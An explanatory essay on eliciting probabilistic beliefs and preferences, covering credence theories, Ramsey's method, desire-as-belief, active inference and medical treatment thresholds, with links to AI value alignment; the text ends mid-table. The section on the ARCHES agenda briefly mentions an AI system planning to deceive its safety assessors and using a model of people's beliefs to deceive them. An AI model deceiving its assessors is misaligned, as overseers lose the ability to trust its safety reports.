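# Eliciting Probabilistic Beliefs and Confidence for Value Alignment

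## What do confidence, preference and elicitation mean, and why connect them to alignment?

Belief elicitation means getting an agent to reveal how confident it is in a claim, and preference elicitation means getting it to reveal what it wants. An agent here is anything that can hold a view and act on it, such as a person, a committee or perhaps an AI system. Economists and psychologists have long done both with people. AI researchers now try both on language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly because they hope to infer what an agent wants from its confidence and choices together.

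That hope is tied to the larger problem of value alignment, which is how to get an AI system to act on what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which developers encode the preferences people show into a reward function (a rule for scoring outputs) and then adjust the model until its outputs score well.

"What people want" can refer to their values or their preferences. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment. In 82% of the papers, people's preferences took the place of their values, and 79% didn't explain what values are at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers, so that wanting a cigarette tonight can conflict with wanting to be healthy next year, and that people form some of their preferences while interacting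 with the system that is supposed to learn them. Preferences are still easier to target than values, because one can ask people about them or watch what they choose.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson says her credence is about 0.8 that she will go to the gym later today and something like 0.9999 that the sun will rise tomorrow. She believes both, but calling each a "belief" doesn't show that she is more confident in the sunrise.

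Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to nothing, gives tea the highest utility of the three. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Expected utility puts the two together. It is the sum of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a long walk and the decision whether to bring an umbrella, and some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose a walker gives 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a walk with an umbrella (rain or no rain) and 0 to a soaking. Her credence in rain is 0.3. Then:

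- leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7;
- taking it has an expected utility of 8.

So she takes it. If her credence had been 0.1, leaving it would have come to 9, and she would have left it. Her choice switches at a credence of exactly 0.2.

Her companion also gives rain a probability of 0.3, but he hardly minds getting wet and rates a soaking at 6. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, so he leaves it. They agree on the chance of rain but act differently. A stranger who sees only that the first walker is carrying an umbrella can't tell whether she expects rain or merely hates getting wet.

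Anyone who uses this formula to reason backwards from choices assumes that the chooser roughly follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but also lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

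### Elicitation and calibration

A friend could elicit the walker's credence in rain in several ways. The friend could ask her for a percentage, which works if she knows her credence and is willing to share it. The friend could offer her bets at various odds, which works if she cares about the money and has no other stake in the weather. Or the friend could watch what she does with the umbrella, which works only if the friend already knows how she feels about getting wet. Economists have also designed payment rules, called proper scoring rules, under which she expects to earn the most by reporting exactly the credence she has. Without some assurance of this kind, her reported probability (the number she states) may differ from her credence.

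Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that probabilities are close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that gives higher numbers to every truth and lower numbers to every falsehood. For example, suppose five out of ten claims are true. Ann gives every claim 50%, so she is perfectly calibrated, since half of her 50% claims are true. Ben gives 60% to each true claim and 40% to each false one. He is badly calibrated, because all of his 60% claims are true and none of his 40% claims are, but he is closer to the truth than Ann on every claim.

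### What is a credence?

Philosophers disagree about what the number measures, and the disagreement has consequences for anyone writing a questionnaire.

The oldest account of confidence treats it as a disposition to bet. As Jackson describes this account, a person has a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow if they would pay up to $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Bruno de Finetti held that credences are such dispositions, while Frank Ramsey made the weaker claim that bets measure credences.

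The best-known counterexample comes from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. They imagine a Zen monk who is quite sure which mountain he is looking at but is indifferent among all things. He has credences, but no bet could interest him. If such a monk is possible, an agent can have a full set of credences and want nothing, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what an agent wants from its confidence. The actions of people with ordinary wants can also misrepresent their beliefs. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Bets are also a poor measure of confidence in claims that nobody can ever verify, because such bets never pay out.

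A second answer is that a credence is just the familiar attitude of confidence. Jackson reports that many epistemologists are moving toward this view, and she thinks real credences can be fuzzy, irrational and incoherent. The view has to explain where the numbers come from, since people don't feel confidence as a number such as 0.8. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* (2026), favours the idea that the numbers represent comparisons. People are more confident of one thing than of another, and if those comparisons fit together in the right way, exactly one assignment of probabilities represents them. The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and 0 to 100 would do as well. Schwarz thinks that "more confident than" must itself ultimately be explained by dispositions to act. Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, doubts that comparisons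 alone can explain statements about ratios, such as being twice as confident of one thing as of another.

The remaining answer is that a credence is a thought about probability. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends a version in which the probability is evidential, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. One attraction of this view is that it explains what is wrong with being 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't. The fault is simply that the two thoughts are inconsistent.

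The standard objection involves Amy, who wonders whether a package has arrived. She knows it has arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain huge prime number is 1 or 3. She also knows the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't calculated it. She would happily bet at even odds that the package has arrived. Yet she doesn't think her evidence supports its arrival to degree 0.5. Her evidence determines the digit, so the support is either 0 or 1, and she can't tell which.

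Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* a probability of 50% to decide what to do, but does not believe it. Similarly, someone might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while knowing that the laws are strictly false. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence or only resembles one.

Schwarz objects on different grounds. We can easily imagine someone who takes bets on a claim and professes confidence in it while judging that the evidence points the other way. That person may be irrational, but the description plainly makes sense, and it wouldn't if credence just were belief about evidential support. Acceptance might cover this case too, but the theory would then rely on the same dispositions to bet and act that the betting account began with.

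Whichever view of Amy's case is right, offering her a bet measures something different from asking how strongly her evidence supports the claim. She bets like someone who assigns the claim a probability of 0.5, but when asked about her evidence, she should answer "completely or not at all, and I don't know which".

Small changes of wording also matter. Jackson recommends asking people how "confident" they are, since "credence" is jargon. Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* that, in ordinary English, this is a different question from how likely they think something is. Suppose Carl thinks that Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. It sounds fine to ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will win, because he thinks she won't. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only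 in things they think are true. His evidence is speakers' reactions to sentences, which vary, and he grants that the two questions are equivalent when someone is rating their own best answer. Still, "how likely" looks like the safer wording for a claim that the respondent may well reject.

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, asked 299 students whether an imaginary friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. Each student got two clues: a stronger or weaker impression of having seen the cap in a lecture, and a fact about how often Tom wears one. About half filled in "I am __% sure" and the rest "I'd say there is a __% chance". The wording made no significant difference to the average number, but students who wrote how sure they were gave more weight to the impression, while those who wrote a chance gave more weight to Tom's habits. These shifts were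 small compared with the effect of the habits themselves, but they mean that two surveys can produce the same average even when their respondents weigh the evidence differently.

### Three claims about confidence and wants

People who connect confidence with alignment may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

- *Confidence alone reveals wants.* Someone who knew all of the walker's credences, and nothing else about her, could work out how she feels about getting wet.
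- *Confidence together with choices reveals wants.* Someone who knew that she puts rain at 0.3, and who saw her pick up the umbrella, could infer something about how much she minds a soaking. (With her other two utilities fixed at 10 and 8, a soaking must be worth less than about 3.3 to her.)
- *Shared confidence produces agreement on what to do.* Walkers who settled on the same credence in rain would make the same decision about umbrellas.

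The companion who doesn't mind the rain is a counterexample to the claim about agreement as a general rule, but the claim could still hold often enough to be useful.

Some of the reasons for hope go back to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which sets out twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. One of them is "calibrated confidence reports", meaning AI systems that attach probabilities to their answers and choices that roughly match how often the systems succeed. In the paper's analogy, an investment salesman named Bob promises Alice a 99% chance of doubling her money. Alice finds that only 65% of the investments Bob had sold with a claimed chance above 95% doubled, and she stops believing his numbers. Charlie makes her the same promise with no track record and almost no market research,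 and she doesn't believe him either.

Critch and Krueger had several uses in mind. Before releasing a powerful system, developers could ask for the probability that it is aligned, or that humans could still stop it. Once running, a system with low confidence in its own alignment could shut down, act conservatively or request more human oversight. A system that could identify where it was unsure could also direct scarce human feedback to those points.

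These uses are sensible. They treat a system's confidence as a trigger for caution, and none of them requires it to reveal what the system wants. Critch and Krueger recognised that the proposal also needs a working definition of alignment for the system to be confident about, and the review by Smart and colleagues suggests that most of the field has not supplied one. There can also be no track record on the gravest question, whether a system will overthrow human society, because nobody wants to find out by releasing it. A confidence report on that question is more like Charlie's promise than Bob's, and has to be judged by the reasons behind it. Critch and Krueger also worried that calibrated safety reports might be harder to get from a system capable of planning to deceive its assessors.

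The calibration research available to cite in 2020 concerned models that made predictions or classifications. Anyone can now ask a language model for a percentage in plain English, but those percentages may not reflect credences the model has.

The same agenda contains a better argument for combining confidence with choices. A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient, and her intern knows that the patient is allergic to it. If the intern assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct, he must conclude that she means harm or that the allergy has gone. More likely, she doesn't know about the allergy. An AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching them is in the same position as the intern. Critch and Krueger point out that if the system doesn't allow for false beliefs, it will conclude that people who fail by mistake wanted to fail. They also warn that a detailed model of someone's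 beliefs would be useful for deceiving that person.

Critch and Krueger illustrated agreement with the example of a workshop organiser. Half of the invitees will come only if the workshop is at a secluded venue. The others would enjoy the venue but wrongly think it is hard to reach by car. The organiser mentions in the advertisement that it is a short taxi ride from the airport, and everybody comes. Correcting one belief was enough because all of the invitees would have liked the venue anyway. Where people want different things, Critch and Krueger expected less from shared beliefs and proposed looking for a plan that everyone could accept, just as a chief executive may find a plan that partly addresses each director's concerns while the directors still disagree about priorities.

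## Can confidence alone show what an agent wants?

Two neighbours have read the same planning notices, and each is 70% confident that the council will build a road past their houses. One runs a café and hopes the road will bring in customers. The other has a baby who wakes easily, and he dreads the noise. Someone who knew only that both had answered "70%" couldn't tell which of them wanted the road.

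More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, even if the stranger learned every credence the café owner has, about lorries, house prices, bus routes and everything else. Another person could have exactly the same credences but the opposite utilities, rating at −5 whatever she rates at 5. Neither would violate expected utility theory, even though they want opposite things.

The example supports the premise, which philosophers trace to David Hume, that beliefs and desires can vary independently. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) presents Hume as holding that no belief rationally requires a particular desire, or vice versa.

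Everyday wants plainly depend on beliefs. The café owner wants the road because she expects customers, and she would stop wanting it if she learned that it would run through a tunnel. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes the standard way of handling this. An agent's desire for something that could come about in several ways combines her desires for each of those ways, weighted by her credences in them. When a possibility is described in full detail, there is only one way it could come about, so her desire for it doesn't depend on her beliefs. The premise that desires don't depend on beliefs therefore holds for what she ultimately cares about, but not for her everyday wants.

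A subtler dependence appears in the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which measures the desirability of a claim by how welcome the news of its truth would be. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) explains that news of something already certain is no news, so its value is neutral, conventionally 0. That "the council will either build the road or not" is certain, so for both neighbours:

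0.7 × (value of hearing "road") + 0.3 × (value of hearing "no road") = 0

If the café owner values the news of the road at +3, she must value the news of its cancellation at −7. The father might value them at −3 and +7. If her credence rose to 0.9 and the gap between the two outcomes stayed at 10, her values would become +1 and −9, because she would already be counting on the road. Her credence therefore fixes the ratio between the values of the good and bad news. It doesn't fix which news is good, as the father's values show, or how much she cares, since +30 and −70 would also satisfy the equation.

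There are exceptions when the credence is about the agent's own wants or choices. If the café owner is 95% sure that she would be miserable without the road, or that she will sign a petition in favour of it, her answer is quite informative about what she wants, provided she knows herself. Credences about what is good seem to be a more general exception of the same kind.

### Credences in claims about value

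Suppose a questionnaire asks Maya how likely she is to be better off if she moves to another city, and she answers 80%. That number is her confidence that moving would make her better off, not the strength of her wish to move.

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) asks whether a desire could equal a belief in this way. He begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is affable and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane because he believes hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved him against all his desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that the voter acted on a cold one, the wish to hire the best candidate.

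An opponent might say that a rational person's cold desires just are beliefs about the good. Lewis turned that thought into an equation, which he called the Desire-as-Belief thesis:

V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(Å) is her credence in the claim that A is good. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, a sequel from 1996, gave a shorter refutation than the original. Applied to Maya, and following the restatement by Bradley and List, it goes like this:

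1. Maya's desire to move equals her credence that moving would be good, both now and after anything she might learn.
2. Learning that she will in fact move doesn't change how desirable moving is to her. This is the invariance requirement.
3. So learning that she will move can't change her credence that moving would be good either. In symbols, P(Å | A) = P(Å), which means that the two claims are probabilistically independent.
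4. But ordinary learning can destroy that independence.

Suppose Maya starts with the credences in the middle column below. A reliable friend then tells her that either she will stay or moving would be bad. Maya updates in the usual Bayesian way, by ruling out the possibility that she will move and moving would be good, then scaling up her other credences until they add up to 1.

| Possibility | Before | After |
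|---|---|---|
| She moves, and moving would be good | 0.40 | 0 |
| She moves, and moving would not be good | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| She stays, and moving would be good | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| She stays, and moving would not be good | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Before the tip, her credence that moving would be good is 0.8, both overall and on the assumption that she moves. Afterwards it is 0.67 overall, but 0 on the assumption that she moves. By the equation, her desire to move is now 0.67 and would drop to 0 if she learned that she was going to move, which violates invariance. Hájek and Pettit point out that weakening the equation to near-equality or proportionality fails too, since the gap can be made large in either direction.

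Bradley and List reply that the friend's tip is a peculiar thing to learn, because it mixes fact with value. They treat each possible world as a pair of states, one of the facts and one of the values, and multiply the probabilities of the two states to get the probability of the world. Learning a plain fact then never changes a credence in a pure value claim, and desire-as-belief is compatible with invariance. Where facts and values are correlated, they see no reason to expect invariance. Their example is an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, and so prefers a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If she learned that she was about to sprint well, she might prefer one that favours sprinters.

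This is a good answer to Lewis, but it doesn't help much with Maya's questionnaire. Whether she would be better off in another city depends on rents, jobs and how often her sister would visit, so her 80% combines uncertainty about those facts with uncertainty about what matters. Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when restricted to complete descriptions of the facts, but no survey question can include a complete description.

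Hájek and Pettit found a different gap in the proof, which assumes that "moving is good" expresses the same claim whoever is thinking it and whatever they have just learned. Some theories of ethics deny this. If "good" means roughly "what I approve of", then the claim can change along with Maya's attitudes, and her desire and her credence can continue to match. The usual objection is that such theories make disagreement hard to explain. When the café owner calls the road good and the father denies it, each is describing their own attitude, and both descriptions can be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can still treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. Even so, Maya's 80% is a much less impressive discovery on this reading, because it is her confidence that she approves of moving, and eliciting it amounts to asking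 her what she wants.

A third reply is that invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. The arithmetic of the two neighbours shows this, because how welcome the news of the road would be depends on how strongly they already expect it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* concludes that Lewis's refutation of the thesis is unsound, but then refutes the thesis with a simpler example. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also calls Lewis's refutation unsound, because it needs an assumption that Lewis's own principles disprove.

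Two friends fall out of a boat and are about to drown. Anyone watching is almost certain that saving either one would be good. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one, but the credence that saving both would be good can't be twice a number that is already close to 1. If the credences were 90% for saving one and 95% for saving both, then under the thesis, rescuing the second friend would add only 5 percentage points of desirability.

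A credence that something is good doesn't measure how good it is. Maya might be 95% sure that moving to a flat one street closer to work would improve her life and only 55% sure that emigrating would, yet want to emigrate far more. This problem matters more for elicitation than the algebra about updating does, because it affects even people who never learn anything that makes updating a problem.

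The natural repair is to ask about degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

V(A) = the sum, over every level of goodness i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

Suppose Maya thinks emigrating has a 55% chance of an outcome worth 40 and a 45% chance of one worth −10. Its expected goodness is 22 − 4.5 = 17.5. The nearer flat has a 95% chance of being worth 2 and a 5% chance of being worth −1, so its expected goodness is 1.85. Ranking her desires by expected goodness gives a sensible order, with emigrating above the flat.

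Philosophers still dispute whether this thesis is consistent with other plausible claims about rational desire. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends a version in which the set of worlds at each level of goodness changes with the agent's attitudes.

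The problem here is how to interpret the 40 and the −10. Broome thinks that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept the formula, because it doesn't specify what makes a world good to a given degree. If Maya's own desires determine this, those numbers are her utilities, and someone has to find them out before her credences are useful. If something else determines it, one must assume that she wants what she thinks is good. These theses are all about ideally rational agents, whereas a real smoker can be 99% sure that he would be better off if he quit and still light another cigarette. It is also hard to reward Maya for answering carefully, because no later event will show whether her 80% was right.

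### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to connect confidence to wants more directly. It describes the brain as a model that predicts its sensory input and reduces the mismatch between the two, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) illustrates the idea with a hungry rat that presses a lever. On this account, the rat presses because it expects not to be hungry in the future and expects itself to press. If wants are predictions, a complete list of an agent's predictions would include its wants.

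The mathematics tells a less exciting story. An active-inference agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, G. In one common form:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − Σ Q(o | π) × log P(o | C)

The sum runs over the observations o that the agent might make. Q(o | π) is the probability it gives to observing o if it follows the plan. P(o | C) is called the prior preference. It is written as a probability distribution over observations, and it gives high numbers to the observations the agent is supposed to seek. *Active inference* (2019) shows where those numbers come from:

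P(o | C) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

U(o) is the utility of the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm gives log P(o | C) = U(o) − a constant. The last term of G is therefore negative expected utility plus a constant that does not affect which plan the agent chooses.

Both neighbours have Q(road) = 0.7, but the café owner might have a prior preference of 0.95 for the road and the father one of 0.05. These preferences amount to utility differences of about 2.9 in opposite directions. A survey that asks how likely the road is will elicit Q, which is the same for both. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) warns against the habit of writing preferences and the model's own predictions with the same letter P, because predictions about the future change as observations come in, and using the same distribution to state the agent's goals leads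 to an inconsistency.

The prior preference mostly comes from whoever builds the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) says that the distribution has to be specified in advance, because these agents generally can't learn what they should do. *Active inference* describes exceptions, in which agents learn preferences of their own. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, estimated the distribution from experts' behaviour, but that is an inference from choices rather than from confidence.

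Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, finds it odd at first sight that utility should be tied to probability. A person born into poverty may correctly expect to go without basic goods but not want to. The defence of the free energy principle is that evolution has given creatures the belief that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in such states left fewer descendants. Gershman notes that as long as the modeller can choose prior preferences to match the utilities, the scheme is Bayesian decision theory in different notation. It could make predictions of its own if prior preferences and utilities didn't match, or if the brain's computations with prior preferences produced characteristic errors.

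Calling all of G a "notational variant" is slightly too strong. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) compared active inference with expected utility in detail and found some real differences. For example, a paraglider can try for a 1 km peak with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km peak with a 40% chance, and failing at either means landing in a chasm worth 0. Both options have the same expected height, 0.6 km, and the same spread of probabilities, so an active-inference agent whose preferences are built from height alone is indifferent. An expected-utility agent picks the lower peak if it dislikes risk and the higher one if it likes risk. The active-inference agent could copy either choice if its prior preference used that agent's utilities instead of height, though Kuhn thinks this fits poorly with the physicalist philosophy behind the theory.

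Expected utility often makes an agent curious even without the information term, so curiosity alone doesn't show that the term adds something new. Kuhn discusses a maze in which one arm holds a reward of 1, the other a penalty of 1, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. Guessing has an expected value of 0. Looking at the cue first and then collecting the reward is worth 1, so an agent that cares only about rewards will look.

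Active inference represents what an agent wants as "prior preferences," which are utility under another name. Its formula adds a claim about how agents trade reward against information, but it takes those preferences as an input.

Some defenders of the theory would reject this verdict, because they intend "wants are predictions" as a claim about minds. In *Agency, choice, and the predictive mind*, desires are webs of prior beliefs, and a single construct serves as both belief and desire. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, likewise calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary. Yon and colleagues object that one state can't do both jobs. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent that her hand is by her side and also that she wants it on the mug. In the theory, a prediction can move the hand only if the brain weights it so heavily that contrary sensory evidence counts for little.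 Yet people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also cite people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but feel compelled to take it.

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) defend active inference by arguing that its models of decisions contain identifiable terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. If so, an observer who knows only the other terms still doesn't know what the agent wants. On a more radical view, wants are themselves predictions that evidence doesn't easily shift. If that view is right, these are still not the predictions people report in surveys. For example, a hungry person would predict, in this sense, that she is fed, but would say she is hungry if asked.

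### "Believing in" and wishful thinking

The father joins a campaign to stop the road. He tells the café owner, "I believe in this campaign," and spends his Saturdays handing out leaflets. When asked how likely the campaign is to succeed, he says 30%. He hasn't contradicted himself, because people who say they believe in a cause, a friend or a half-written novel are usually announcing a commitment, and they can sensibly commit to something they think is unlikely to succeed.

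The two kinds of belief are judged by different standards. A quiet street would be wonderful for the baby, which is a good reason to put effort into the campaign but not to raise one's estimate of its chance of success. "Strongly" also means something different in each. A person who believes strongly in a campaign will stick with it through setbacks, whereas a person who strongly believes that it will succeed would be surprised if it failed. If a survey asked the father how strongly he believes in the campaign, from 0 to 100, he might well answer 95, and an analyst who recorded that as his credence would overstate it by 65 points.

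Some sentences could be either forecasts or targets. When an organiser says "We'll have a thousand signatures by Friday", she could be predicting the total or setting a target that helps the volunteers plan their week. If it is a target, we can learn a good deal from it about what she wants, because it shows where she means to put her effort, as a choice would. Her forecast could be much lower.

Wishful thinking might also reveal what people want, but an observer would need to know more than how confident they are. If hoping for something makes people more confident of it, the observer could look for people whose credences are higher than their evidence supports. Suppose the planning notices support a probability of 0.6 for the road. The café owner may be at 0.7 because she is hopeful, but the father may be at 0.7 because he is anxious and expects the worst, and either may have learned more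 from a councillor. To infer hope from the extra 0.1, the observer would need to know what evidence each neighbour has, how strongly it supports the road, and whether that neighbour's hopes and fears tend to raise or lower their confidence. A long record of the father's forecasts about things he wanted or feared might show how his feelings affect his confidence, but only if the observer already knew from another source what he wanted and feared.

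## Can confidence and choices together show what an agent wants?

Choices are the other obvious source of evidence about what an agent wants. If the father would give up a month's wages to have the road cancelled, we can tell that he dreads it without studying his forecasts. Most choices are harder to interpret because they depend on what people expect as well as what they want, as with the walker's umbrella.

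In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to solve for both unknowns, given enough choices and some strong assumptions about the chooser.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" assumes that people prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The observer knows neither the utilities nor the credences, so it is hard to know where to start. Ramsey started from a symmetry. Suppose Nora prefers a week by the sea to a book.

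1. *Find a claim whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself.* Ramsey called such a claim ethically neutral. Whether a particular coin lands heads will usually do. Whether her brother passes his exam won't, because she would care about that even with nothing staked on it.

2. *Check that she believes it to degree one half.* Offer her "the sea if heads, the book if tails" or "the book if heads, the sea if tails". Suppose she doesn't mind which she gets. If h is her credence in heads, then h × U(sea) + (1 − h) × U(book) = h × U(book) + (1 − h) × U(sea). This rearranges to (2h − 1) × (U(sea) − U(book)) = 0. She prefers the sea to the book, so the second bracket isn't zero, and h must be 0.5.

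3. *Use the coin to scale her utilities.* Give the sea 100 and the book 0. Then look for something she would swap evenly for a coin toss between them. If that is a bicycle, its utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If she would swap a toss between the bicycle and the book for a dinner, the dinner gets 25. More tosses fill in the scale as finely as anyone likes.

4. *Read her other credences from bets.* Suppose Nora is indifferent between the dinner and a gamble that pays the sea if it snows before Christmas and the book if it doesn't. Then 25 = s × 100 + (1 − s) × 0, so her credence in snow, s, is 0.25.

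Nora's choices show both her utilities and her credence, without anyone asking how confident she is about anything. The numbers 100 and 0 were arbitrary, though. Her utilities form what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* calls an interval scale, like temperature, so her choices show that the bicycle is halfway between the book and the sea, but not that the sea is "twice as good" as the bicycle.

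The method relies on several assumptions. The algebra in step 2 requires Nora's credences in heads and tails to add up to 1. Step 3 requires her to have no feelings about gambling as such. If she dislikes risk, she might swap the first toss for a mere dinner, and the observer would wrongly place the dinner's value halfway between those of the toss's two outcomes. The method also assumes ethical neutrality, which is awkward because it seems to require knowing something about what Nora cares about before measuring it. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a similar theorem without this assumption. Step 4 assumes that a week by the sea is worth as much to her in a snowy winter as in a mild one.

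### What Savage, Anscombe and Aumann added

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) replaced Ramsey's sketch with a full theorem. Savage treated an act as a list of outcomes, one for each possible state of the world, and set out conditions that a rational person's preferences among acts should meet. The best known is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome when it snows, that outcome shouldn't affect which act Nora prefers. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of credences and one scale of utilities (apart from the choice of zero and unit).

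Savage measured confidence by comparing bets, without using a coin. Nora counts as more confident of snow than of her team winning the cup if she would rather bet on snow for the same prize. These comparisons give exact numbers only if she can also compare bets on ever more finely divided events, so the theory requires infinitely many states.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reintroduced gambling devices. They distinguished "roulette lotteries", which have known physical chances, from "horse lotteries", which don't. (JonahS, in notes on the paper, finds them vague about what makes a chance physical, but thinks they mean chances that can be worked out from frequencies.) The wheel makes Nora's credence in snow easy to find. We can ask whether she would rather win the week by the sea if it snows or if a wheel with 100 slots stops on one of the first ten, then repeat the question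 with more winning slots. If she switches to the wheel at 25 slots, her credence in snow is 0.25.

*Bayes Without Bernoulli* says this device makes the derivation considerably simpler, and then derives credences without assuming that the person's attitude to risk fits expected utility. That makes sense, because both options Nora compares are gambles for the same prize, so a dislike of gambling affects them equally. Her utilities are harder to recover because they still depend on an assumption about how she treats risk.

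### Reading priorities from a treatment threshold

Observers can seldom offer people a coin toss between a bicycle and a book. Instead, they watch the decisions people have to make anyway, and many medical decisions are yes or no.

Suppose a doctor thinks the probability that a patient has a disease is p, and no further tests are available. Let c_FP be how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient (a false positive) than to leave that patient alone. Let c_FN be how much worse it is to send a sick patient home (a false negative) than to treat that patient.

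Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Not treating has an expected cost of p × c_FN. She should therefore treat when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this threshold to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Pauker and Kassirer wrote it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). B is c_FN and H is c_FP, so the two formulas are the same.

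The threshold should be low when missing the disease is much worse than treating it needlessly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when they think it fairly unlikely. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

An observer can use the same formula backwards. Suppose a doctor starts treating at p = 0.2. Then c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 0.2, so c_FN = 4 × c_FP, which means she treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. The walker also switched at 0.2 because she had the same ratio, losing 2 points for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 8 for getting soaked.

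A single decision gives only a bound. If the doctor treats a patient at p = 0.3, a missed illness must be at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If she declines to treat another at p = 0.1, it can be at most 9 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions would pin down the threshold. To get within ε of it, with at most a probability δ of failing, an observer needs about

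ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d is how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. Even then, a threshold somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25 leaves a cost ratio anywhere from 5.7 down to 3.

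Laidlaw and Russell also proved that decisions made with certainty don't reveal the ratio. Whatever their priorities, officials would let through a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so that decision doesn't show how they weigh public health against liberty. Their decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result reveals much more, because officials with different priorities will disagree. Uncertainty therefore helps the observer, provided the observer knows how uncertain the officials are.

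No matter how many decisions we observe, they show only how much an agent minds one kind of mistake relative to the other. Two doctors for whom this ratio is the same will treat the same patients, even if one cares much more about both kinds of mistake.

### The same switch at a different probability

In practice, the observer usually sees the agent's choice switch at some value of a variable other than p. Suppose an emergency room doctor treats for a heart attack whenever a patient scores 6 or more out of 10 on a symptom checklist. The priorities we can infer from this cutoff depend on how likely she thinks a heart attack is at a score of 6.

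| Her credence in a heart attack at a score of 6 | How bad she considers a missed heart attack, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times as bad |
| 0.2 | 4 times as bad |
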